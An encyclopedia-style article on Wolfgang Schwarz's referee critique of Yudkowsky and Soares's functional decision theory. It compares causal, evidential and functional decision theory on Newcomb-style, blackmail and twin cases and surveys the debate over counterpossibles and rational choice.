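# Wolfgang Schwarz's critique of functional decision theory

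## The paper, its referee and the case for functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. According to FDT, a person should ask which output of her decision procedure would turn out best, counting the effects of that output wherever the procedure runs and wherever someone has predicted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed it as a replacement for causal and evidential decision theory. Philosophers have mostly been split between those two theories since the 1970s. FDT has a large following among the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays and the website LessWrong, but academic decision theorists have mostly ignored or rejected it.

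Wolfgang Schwarz is one of the few to explain publicly what they think is wrong with functional decision theory (FDT). He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in December 2018 he published his objections to the theory, along with the main complaints from his report, in a blog post titled *On Functional Decision Theory*. According to his curriculum vitae, he took his doctorate at Bielefeld in 2006, spent most of the next eight years at the Australian National University, and has worked at Edinburgh since 2015. His subjects include decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and the philosophy of language. In 2018 he also published a journal article on a notion that FDT depends on heavily, subjunctive conditional probability, which is the probability that something would be so if something else were.

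### How the three theories reason

The standard test is Newcomb's Problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

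All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. For each act a, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome o by its probability if she does a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

They differ over the word "if".

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" means "if the agent learned that she performs this act". She should choose the act with the highest expected utility given that evidence. If she learned that she one-boxes, she could be 99% confident that box B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learned that she two-boxes, she would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected utility, so she one-boxes.

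Causal decision theorists object that an agent should not evaluate an option by supposing she has learned that she takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and give the example of someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she picked up the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would just be poorer. Philosophers call this second kind of supposition subjunctive. It considers what would be the case if something were so, rather than what to believe on learning that it is so.

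Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected consequences, counting only what the act could bring about. In Newcomb's Problem, nothing she does now can change whether box B contains money. Let p be her probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she two-boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually gets only $1,000.

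Like CDT, FDT uses the subjunctive "if", but it changes what the agent supposes. A follower of CDT imagines her body acting differently and holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. A follower of FDT treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She imagines that function having a different output, and changes everything that depends on the output. This includes the predictor's forecast, because a good predictor works from an accurate model of how the agent decides. So the agent compares a world in which the function returns "one-box" and box B is 99% likely to be full with a world in which it returns "two-box" and the box is 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she one-boxes, and she need not believe that her choice affects the past to do so.

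Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the forecast and the act subjunctive dependence, and explain it with calculators. If one working calculator shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, another on the far side of the universe will show the same, because both results depend on the same computation, though neither calculator has affected the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

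Functional decision theory has difficulty with counterpossibles, which are suppositions that could not be true. If a function yields "one-box" on some input, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it yields "two-box" on that input is a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

### Schwarz's three cases

Schwarz introduces FDT by way of three stories in which, on the usual view among decision theorists, a person would be better off irrational.

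In Blackmail, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and can demand hush money. If she does, and he refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret also comes out and both suffer. Paying would hurt him less, and Stormy blackmails him because she knows this. She would have left him alone if she had known that he would expose her despite the greater harm to himself. CDT implies that Donald, once blackmailed, should pay, while FDT implies that he should refuse. In Schwarz's later, sharper version, paying $1 once saves the victim from ruin. The blackmailer predicts her victims extremely reliably but can err, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to him again, so protecting his reputation gives him no reason to refuse.

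Yudkowsky and Soares have their own blackmail case, with figures that explain the refusal. The blackmailer demands $1,000, and exposure would cost the agent $1,000,000. If the agent's function yields "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000. If it yields "refuse", the agent gets a letter only when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. Suppose this happens 0.09% of the time. Her average loss is then $900, which is less than $1,000, so she refuses, even with the letter in her hand. At an error rate above 0.1%, refusing has the higher average loss and she pays, so FDT is not a blanket rule against paying blackmailers.

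In Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin, Twinky and her clone have been arrested. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. If Twinky follows causal decision theory, she confesses, because whatever the clone does, confessing shortens her own sentence, from ten years to five or from one year to none. The clone reasons the same way, so they serve five years each. If Twinky follows FDT, she stays silent, because she reasons that both women run the same procedure and so compares only five years each with one year each.

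The third case is Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary problem, but the participant can see whether the million is there. Schwarz says only that the predictor is very good. Whatever the participant sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so CDT again implies two-boxing. Here EDT does too, because she already knows what the boxes contain.

FDT implies one-boxing even for an agent who can see the million. A conventional agent discards the possibilities that her observations rule out. An FDT agent instead uses the observation to determine which input she is choosing an output for, here "the box is full". Yudkowsky and Soares again assume a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and who fills the box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it full. If the output is "one-box", the agent will probably see a full box and take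 the million, but if the predictor errs, the agent will see an empty box and take the $1,000. Her average payoff is $990,010. If the output is "two-box", she will probably see an empty box, and her average payoff is $11,000. Schwarz calls the theory's advice in all three cases "insane".

### What speaks for the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares start by observing that one-boxers leave Newcomb's Problem rich. The standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, as an eccentric might pay people to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such an eccentric rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about what the agent will do, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

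EDT can offer that much as well, so they need a case against it. The traditional one is the Smoking Lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although giving it up does not protect her from cancer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently both one-box and smoke. A follower of FDT does both by the same rule, because the predictor models her decision and the lesion does not. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that the two cases differ. If a causal decision theorist is offered a way to bind herself to one-box ahead of time, she will accept because it raises her chance of getting a million, but she will decline a way to bind herself not to smoke because it does nothing for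 her health.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the Smoking Lesion "badly confused", since it needs an agent who does not know her own desires. Their better example is XOR Blackmail, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty writes to her that either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the FDT paper, gives the FDT reasoning for refusing. If the agent's function yields "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 when there are termites and nothing when there are none. If it yields "pay", she still loses $1,000,000 when there are termites, and she loses $1,000 when there are none. Her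 decision does not affect whether there are termites, so she gains nothing by paying.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, FDT recommends a different choice from both CDT and EDT. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. A follower of FDT would pay, so she can promise honestly and gets the ride.

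Many people who would take both boxes when they can see that both are full feel that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure. In each, someone grants a benefit worth a million only to those who will afterwards give up a thousand. They suspect that people judge the cases differently for a moral reason, since a hitchhiker who doesn't pay cheats his rescuer. This is probably their most effective argument, because it starts from a verdict that many of their opponents share.

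| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's Problem | take both boxes | take one | take one |
| Smoking Lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| XOR Blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin | confess | stay silent | stay silent |
| Transparent Newcomb | take both boxes | take both boxes | take one |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | do not pay | do not pay | pay |
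| Blackmail | pay | pay | refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares add an argument from precommitment. If warned in time, followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to one-box in the transparent problem, but this takes foresight and sometimes money. A follower of FDT needs neither, because she acts as she would have bound herself to act. CDT also implies that an agent should, given the chance, alter herself to stop using CDT in future problems, and they doubt that such a theory can be the right account of rationality.

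FDT's inventors make their broadest claim about what they call fair problems, which reward agents for what they do or would do and not for which theory they hold. In the version Schwarz refereed, they claimed that in all such problems "FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT (and often better)". They are a little more guarded in the public version, where they write that FDT "does appear to be superior" in fair problems and that they know of no intuitively fair case in which it loses to a rival, but admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. How to measure who does better is also disputed.

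### The review

The paper had already gone through one round of revision when Schwarz wrote his report. He recommended that the journal, which he does not name, accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected it instead, and he says he understands why. He does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the two men are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". He calls many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts gems, but says he has always struggled with the ones on decision theory.

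Schwarz thinks that FDT is wrong and that the paper was not fit to publish as it stood. He doesn't treat the first judgement as a reason for the second, since he is "rarely convinced" by the arguments in published papers either. He thinks a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly placed in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He found that this one met only the first standard.

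Some of Schwarz's complaints concern the theory's definition and the claims that it performs better than its rivals, while others concern scholarship. FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, both of which grew out of cases like Blackmail and the twins, but the draft mentioned neither. (The public version cites a later article by Gauthier, but not the book or Fisher.) He says the draft discussed only the computer scientist Judea Pearl's comparatively sketchy formulation of CDT, although there are many detailed ones. The draft also assumed that an evidential decision theorist who is certain she will do something must do it, apparently because the value of any act with probability zero is undefined. Schwarz replies that many writers on probability deny that such values are undefined, and that he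 cannot see why an act with an undefined value should rank below one with a defined value.

Schwarz's most important complaint about the case for FDT is that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if everyone agreed that CDT and EDT both fail in some cases. Schwarz knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he finds problematic. He suspects that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, would say the same of EDT. Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that cases like the Smoking Lesion would have to be very unusual to count against EDT. If so, there is no agreed failure for a third theory to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point about the Smoking Lesion in the public version of their paper. XOR Blackmail is harder to dismiss as a counterexample to EDT, and Schwarz's post does not discuss it.

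He still thought a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made the paper publishable. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. By his account, this one failed mainly because its presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", not because its authors were outsiders. When a commenter drew his attention to a LessWrong reply in May 2020, Schwarz restated the only claims he had meant to make: that FDT is counter-intuitive, that the arguments for it do not persuade him, and that the paper he read left the theory formally underdeveloped and presented it badly.

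### The reception among philosophers

That same month, a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The paper offered new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and presented FDT as the theory that handles both sets. According to MIRI, it grew out of material that Yudkowsky and Soares had cut from early drafts of their own paper. Its acceptance fits Schwarz's account of the rejection, since a better-presented paper on the same theory could get past referees, though it also had a professional philosopher, Benjamin Levinstein, as co-author.

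The paper's publication did not win converts to FDT. Eight months earlier, on 13 September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill had posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He wrote that many rationalists took FDT very seriously and academic decision theorists did not, but that the academics had said little about it in public. His post was partly meant to fill that gap, though he described himself as not much of a decision theorist.

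In October 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's post said he would "correct the record" and claimed that FDT passes every test while its rivals do not. Schwarz answered the technical points and added, as an anecdotal observation, that "the hubris with which it is usually defended" was another reason for the theory's poor standing. He wrote that philosophers like discussions in which each side takes the other's arguments seriously.

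Nobody seems to have surveyed academic decision theorists on FDT, so the available counts are impressions. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a critic of the theory, wrote in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that Levinstein was the only academic decision theorist who accepted it. The blogger lowered the count to zero after learning that Levinstein does not. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), someone who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist asked to be counted as a supporter. This writer still concedes that the critics are right about the theory as stated, because it relies on counterpossible reasoning and nobody has defined what makes two algorithms the same.

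## Whether the theory is defined well enough to give advice

### Two questions treated as one

In his referee report, Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse what would happen if an agent did A with what would happen if FDT recommended A. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes sees that box B is empty. If she took only box B, she would get nothing. But if FDT recommended taking only box B, the predictor would probably have foreseen her choice and put the million in. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote much of the draft as if the two were the same, so that she should take only box B because she would get a million if she did.

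On that reading, FDT is a form of CDT. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Howard Sobel, and James Joyce all formulated CDT so that the value of an act depends on what would be the case if the agent performed it. FDT would share this rule and differ only about what would be the case. Schwarz thinks ordinary English settles that question against Yudkowsky and Soares. The box is empty and nothing the agent does can fill it, so if she took it she would get an empty box. How much money one-boxers make in the long run doesn't affect what that sentence means. Following the philosopher Terry Horgan, he allows that with a very reliable predictor people can also hear the sentence in a "backtracking" sense, in which they imagine a past that would have led to the act, but the plain sense remains available.

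Schwarz's Blackmail case shows that FDT can't be evaluating an act by what would happen if the agent did it. In this case, Stormy can threaten Donald and demand payment. FDT implies that Donald should refuse to pay, because someone who refuses is less likely to receive a demand. So when he evaluates refusing, he considers a situation in which Stormy never threatens him and he refuses nothing. This can't be what would happen if he refused, since it is trivially true that if he refused, he would refuse. Schwarz therefore advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent did A, and to say instead that she should evaluate A in a problem P by supposing only that FDT outputs A in P.

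The formal definition in the public version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper fits this proposal, because the agent varies the output of her function and lets her act follow from it. The prose is less consistent, since they introduce the expected utility formula for all three theories with a hypothetical in which the agent performs the act.

### Supposing what could not be true

Schwarz's wording removes the confusion but keeps the counterpossible. Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would have an operation that calculates, for any mathematical sentence, how probable everything else would be if it were true. They write that nobody knows how to define one, so they borrow a tool from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Pearl represents causes as a graph with arrows between variables. To suppose that someone acts differently, one changes the variable for her act, recomputes everything downstream and leaves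 the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same to a variable for the output of the agent's decision function. Arrows run from this variable to the act and the prediction in their graph for Newcomb's Problem, while in their graph for the Smoking Lesion an arrow runs to the act but none to the cancer.

An agent who has the graph can calculate what FDT recommends, but she needs the graph before she starts. FDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's Problem because of the arrow that leads to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares draw such arrows by judgement in their examples. They grant that they have no general method for finding them, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

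Schwarz worries that no sensible method exists, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. He illustrates this with the classic proof that there is no largest prime. If there were one, multiplying all the primes together and adding one would give a prime larger than the largest. In such proofs, mathematicians accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows from A, even if B is a contradiction. If FDT agents reason in the same way, they must accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and would hold a million, and would hold a round square. They would then have no basis for comparing their options. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336, the laws of nature would be so different that there might be no atoms or electrons, and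 nothing of value either.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how one particular prediction would change. But the comparison is not very close, because a mathematician who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true is working out what to believe if it is false, whereas an FDT agent in Newcomb's Problem is almost certain that her function returns "one-box" and has to suppose that it doesn't.

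It is also doubtful whether her degrees of belief are still probabilities once she supposes this. Schwarz assumes that she remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because if she is no longer sure whether 0 equals 1, "all bets are off". Those axioms entail that her function does not have the output she is supposing. Under the laws of probability, anyone who is certain of some premises must be certain of whatever they entail, and she is not. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's critique, replies with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. He thinks this answers much of the objection. But he adds that researchers have so far used it only for something closer to EDT's "if", and he calls the problem of defining logical counterfactuals "a grave difficulty".

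If an FDT agent's beliefs are incoherent, FDT also loses a general argument for it. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. One typical condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Decision theorists use these theorems to defend their rules without relying on intuitions about cases. Joyce proved one in 1999 that covers both CDT and EDT, because it leaves open which kind of supposition the agent uses. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it also covers FDT.

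Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that when an agent supposes an act A, her probabilities stay coherent and A is true under that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to replace "supposing A" with "supposing that FDT recommends A", and A may then be false. For example, if FDT recommends refusing blackmail, the victim probably gets no demand and so does not refuse. Schwarz would like to know which of CDT's conditions on preference they reject, and to see a theorem made for FDT, though he calls both optional.

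This supposition is so general that it would cause trouble even if it could be true. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but FDT's output on a given input is not tied to any time or place. In November 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's post, D, described three identical autopilots that steer a plane by majority vote, many times a second. D argued that to evaluate a different command, an autopilot that follows FDT must assume that all three gave different commands at every similar moment of the flight so far, which contradicts the instrument readings. D concluded that the plane would crash. Schwarz disagreed, because we can reason about suppositions we know are false, but he accepted that the supposition changes the past.

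Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output in one problem changes FDT's outputs in others. Say that FDT outputs B in problem P and B′ in problem P′. When the agent supposes that FDT outputs A in P, does FDT still output B′ in P′? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem inconsistent about whether an agent's decisions on different inputs vary together. In the transparent problem, they vary what the agent does on seeing a full box and hold fixed what she would do on seeing an empty one. But they also argue that a follower of FDT who hates exercise will go to the gym today, because if she skips this session she should expect to skip the later ones too, even though today's decision and next week's have slightly different inputs. They say that the two decisions will be the same if there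 are no relevant differences between them, but they don't say which differences are relevant.

### Why not suppose something possible?

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents could exist, even if they don't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that she is certain she follows FDT and holds this fixed whatever else she supposes, but Schwarz could not find their reason for this assumption.

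In the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor predicts the function she actually uses. They argue that, for the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine her actual function behaving like the other one, which is again a counterpossible.

This seems too quick. A predictor who studied the agent beforehand would have made a different forecast if the agent had been someone who decides differently, and none of that is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reason to want the counterpossible when there is no such causal link, as with the calculators on opposite sides of the universe. Two strangers who happen to reason identically might face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one had been a different kind of person, the other would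 have stayed the same, so Schwarz's supposition gives neither a reason to stay silent.

### The treatment of other theories

A theory built on Schwarz's supposition would look much like Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. The public version of "Functional Decision Theory" lists other forerunners, including the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, but does not explain how FDT differs from their proposals.

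Schwarz also thinks that the draft misdescribed rival theories. In the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that EDT commits an agent to any act she is certain she will perform, but they add a case that does not need certainty. An agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so EDT implies that she should take the $1. This case avoids Schwarz's objection about acts of probability zero, but it applies only to an agent who already expects to make the worse choice.

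Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT, like FDT, relies on impossible situations. They argue that in Newcomb's Problem, a causal decision theorist imagines the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Schwarz replies that when we consider what would happen if she took one box, we also imagine her decision function returning "one-box". He thinks that even Pearl's theory can probably do without impossible propositions here, and that the theories of David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly can.

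### What depends on the agent's algorithm

MacAskill raises the separate problem that most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithm or anything like it. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor might only check where the agent is from, or she might know how the agent has chosen before. With the usual sums in the boxes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. FDT would seem to treat such predictions as mere correlations and recommend two-boxing, although recommending one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem was a large part of its appeal.

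Levinstein and Soares accept, for example, that if 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed follower of FDT should two-box. But they do not require the predictor to run a copy of the agent. In one of their cases, Death has an appointment book that lists where each person will be, and he knows nothing about how people decide. They write that if the book is reliable, its contents still depend on the agent's decision procedure. FDT's advice therefore depends on whether the forecast would have been different if the agent's procedure had produced a different output. Judging that requires a theory of counterpossibles, which FDT lacks.

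MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note", and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it is incomplete. They write that there is as yet no full theory of logical counterfactuals, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together, and that FDT needs both unless someone finds another way to specify it. They defend going ahead on the ground that it is clear what depends on what in all the problems in their paper. That is reasonable for exact copies, but less so for the imperfect human predictors they have in mind when they call Newcomb-like problems common in practice.

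Demski is willing to two-box when the predictor's method is very crude. MacAskill answers that the theory then loses much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly deny this, because they use the difference between a predictor and a lesion to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between the two. He imagines a physical condition that both makes people one-box and puts money in the box, then adds an agent who checks for the condition and fills the box accordingly. If she is made gradually more sophisticated, FDT's recommendation must flip at some point. Demski replies that every expected utility theory has thresholds where a tiny change reverses the advice, and that the same can happen in CDT when the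 causal structure changes slightly.

MacAskill argues from an example about calculators that there is no fact about which algorithm something runs. A foreign calculator works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, the two calculators run different algorithms, but if it marks positive numbers, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing beyond our interpretation determines which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. If he is right, functional decision theory implies that an agent should one-box on one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two-box on another.

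Defenders of FDT on LessWrong answered in 2026 that notation doesn't matter as long as one output can be worked out from the other. One of them described a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs, the first in a red room and the second in a blue room. Their programming languages differ only in that capital and small letters have swapped roles. We can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes its behaviour, and that swapping "red" and "blue" throughout a valid computation leaves it valid. So if the first program cooperates, the second does too.

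This answers the calculator example well, but it covers only exact translations, not a predictor with a rough model of the agent. It also requires that the agent has not yet worked out what she will do. If she could already prove that her function returns "cooperate", assuming that it returns "defect" would again let her derive anything.

### Whether causal decision theory is any better off

The same defenders argue that CDT rests on equally weak foundations. They say that Pearl's definition of an intervention is circular, and that it's unclear whether any fact determines which possible world is "closest" to ours, as Lewis's theory requires. Demski also thinks that physics is mathematics, so a causal decision theorist who asks what would happen if she acted differently is asking about a mathematical falsehood too.

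Schwarz would not defend Pearl's version of CDT. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, he finds three problems with using causal graphs to state the theory, and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly what Lewis and Skyrms proposed. He also has doubts about CDT in general. In *Why would you do that?*, a 2019 blog post, he says he is generally happy with the theory but worries about "how it should be spelled out".

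Determinism is one difficulty. If the laws of nature are deterministic and an agent does not in fact do A, then any world in which she does A has either different laws or a different distant past. Schwarz thinks both options cause problems. He has since examined a theory Gallow published in 2023, which is meant to keep both the laws and the past intact, and was not convinced.

The post is mainly about the agent's motives. Suppose that someone who is afraid of heights stays away from a cliff edge, and we ask what would have happened if she had gone there. If we assume she would have had good reasons to go, she presumably wouldn't have been afraid. She may well prefer standing at the edge without fear to staying away in fear, so CDT would wrongly imply that she should have gone. If we instead hold her fear fixed, she must have walked to the edge because of a glitch in her brain. She would then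 turn around at once and look for a doctor, which isn't the situation we want to consider either.

A commenter named Dmitri suggested that when we suppose things, we hold certain background assumptions fixed, for instance that people act for reasons that continue to motivate them. Schwarz remained uneasy, and he asked what she would say if she had no reason at all to go to the edge and someone asked her why she was going.

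These admissions weaken Schwarz's October 2022 claim that CDT and EDT have "fully precise formulations" while FDT is "still only a sketch". CDT's formulas are precise once someone has settled how to suppose an act, but Schwarz is unsure how to do that. FDT's formula is also precise once someone supplies the graph.

Still, CDT is in a much better position. Schwarz can describe both versions of the walk to the cliff and say what is wrong with each, but nobody can yet describe the situation in which a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that their equation has "shakier philosophical foundations" than the one for CDT, because Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, and there is no such method for FDT's arrows.

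### An attempt to supply the graph

The Alignment Forum post *operationalizing fdt* tries to fill this gap. It starts from the question of what an agent should do with things she has already observed. In FDT's graph, these can include things downstream of her act, which is impossible in an ordinary causal graph because everything downstream of an act lies in the future. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, being in the city depends on whether her algorithm pays, and by the time she has to pay she can see that she is in the city. If she keeps that observation fixed, she has nothing to gain by paying. The post therefore defines the supposition in two steps. The agent cuts the arrows that lead into the output of her algorithm, and she forgets whatever she has observed downstream of it.

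The author looks for the arrows the way researchers look for causes, by checking which facts stop being informative about each other once a third fact is known. This requires probabilities for mathematical facts from before the agent knew them. The agent might take these from an earlier state of her own beliefs, or from an earlier stage of a logical inductor, a program that carries out logical induction. Another proposal counts two facts as connected if a proof of one would help in writing a proof of the other. This works even for facts the agent already knows.

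The approach partly avoids Schwarz's worry that anything follows from a falsehood, because the graph comes from a state of ignorance in which neither output has been ruled out. But graphs that fit the same probabilities can imply different things about what would happen if the agent's output changed. The author hopes realistic graphs contain enough detail to settle most such cases, but takes no position on the Smoking Lesion and concedes that one step of the procedure still relies on intuition.

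## Whether refusing blackmail and leaving money behind can be rational

Even if someone supplied the missing account of counterpossibles, Schwarz would still reject FDT because of what it recommends. His main example is the sharper version of Blackmail, in which the victim must pay $1 or be ruined. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. He asks why it matters that someone who refuses would probably never have received the demand. The victim has already received it and can no longer choose to avoid this situation.

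Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks not paying would be insane, Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. In a later exchange on LessWrong, he added that a counter-intuitive view needs better arguments than an intuitive one, and bet that most people would share his intuitions about these cases.

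### Whether the victim might not be real

In 2019 a LessWrong user called dxu suggested that Schwarz's question assumes that how someone got into a situation is irrelevant to what she should do, because she is already in it. According to dxu, this assumption is extremely persuasive but false. Schwarz replied in May 2020 that he does generally believe it and had found no convincing argument against it in the paper or in dxu's comment.

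dxu starts from the fact that an outcome can depend on something that never happens. Suppose a predictor gives you $500 if she predicts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Nobody plays the game, but whether you get the money depends on how it would have gone. A blackmailer also decides what to do by considering how her victim would respond. So, dxu argues, someone who seems to be facing a demand may be only the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's prediction, and her own choice settles which she is. If she pays, she is almost certainly real. If she refuses, she is probably hypothetical, and her refusal spares the real person.

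Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu probably meant, but he didn't see why it should matter to rational choice.

Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that real doubt about whether the victim is simulated would not favour FDT over CDT. If the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation, the victim may wonder whether she is inside it. But if she cares about the real person, CDT can recommend refusing too, because a refusal inside the simulation causes the blackmailer to leave that person alone. With Schwarz's stakes, CDT may still recommend paying. If she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and expects the real person to pay, refusing gives her an even chance of saving that person $1 and an even chance of ruin.

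dxu allows that the blackmailer might not run a simulation at all, in which case the hypothetical victim has no experiences. But then the victim would have to doubt whether she exists, and anyone who is wondering what to do can rule that out. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a self-interested simulation would not care what happens to someone outside it. A LessWrong commenter largely accepted this, and replied that he is not selfish in that way. That concedes a good deal, because the agents in the standard cases care only about themselves.

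### How reliable the blackmailer must be

Other defenders say that followers of FDT never face the choice. One of them, in a point-by-point reaction to Schwarz on LessWrong, argued that Stormy would know that a follower of FDT won't pay and so would not blackmail him, which makes it irrelevant how he would fare if she did. A commenter on Schwarz's blog had made a similar argument in January 2019. Schwarz replied to both that the predictors in his cases are fallible, so a follower of FDT can face a demand, and he then does worse than a follower of CDT.

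The advice now depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, and the sums from Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail case generalise. Let paying cost d and refusing cost L, and let p be the probability that she correctly predicts the victim's response. If his function yields "pay", he gets a demand with probability p, so his expected loss is pd. If it yields "refuse", he gets one only when she errs, so his expected loss is (1 − p)L. FDT therefore implies that he should refuse only if

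p > L / (L + d)

| Demand | Loss from refusing | FDT refuses if the blackmailer's accuracy is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 50.3% |
| $1 | $9 | 90% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 99.999% |

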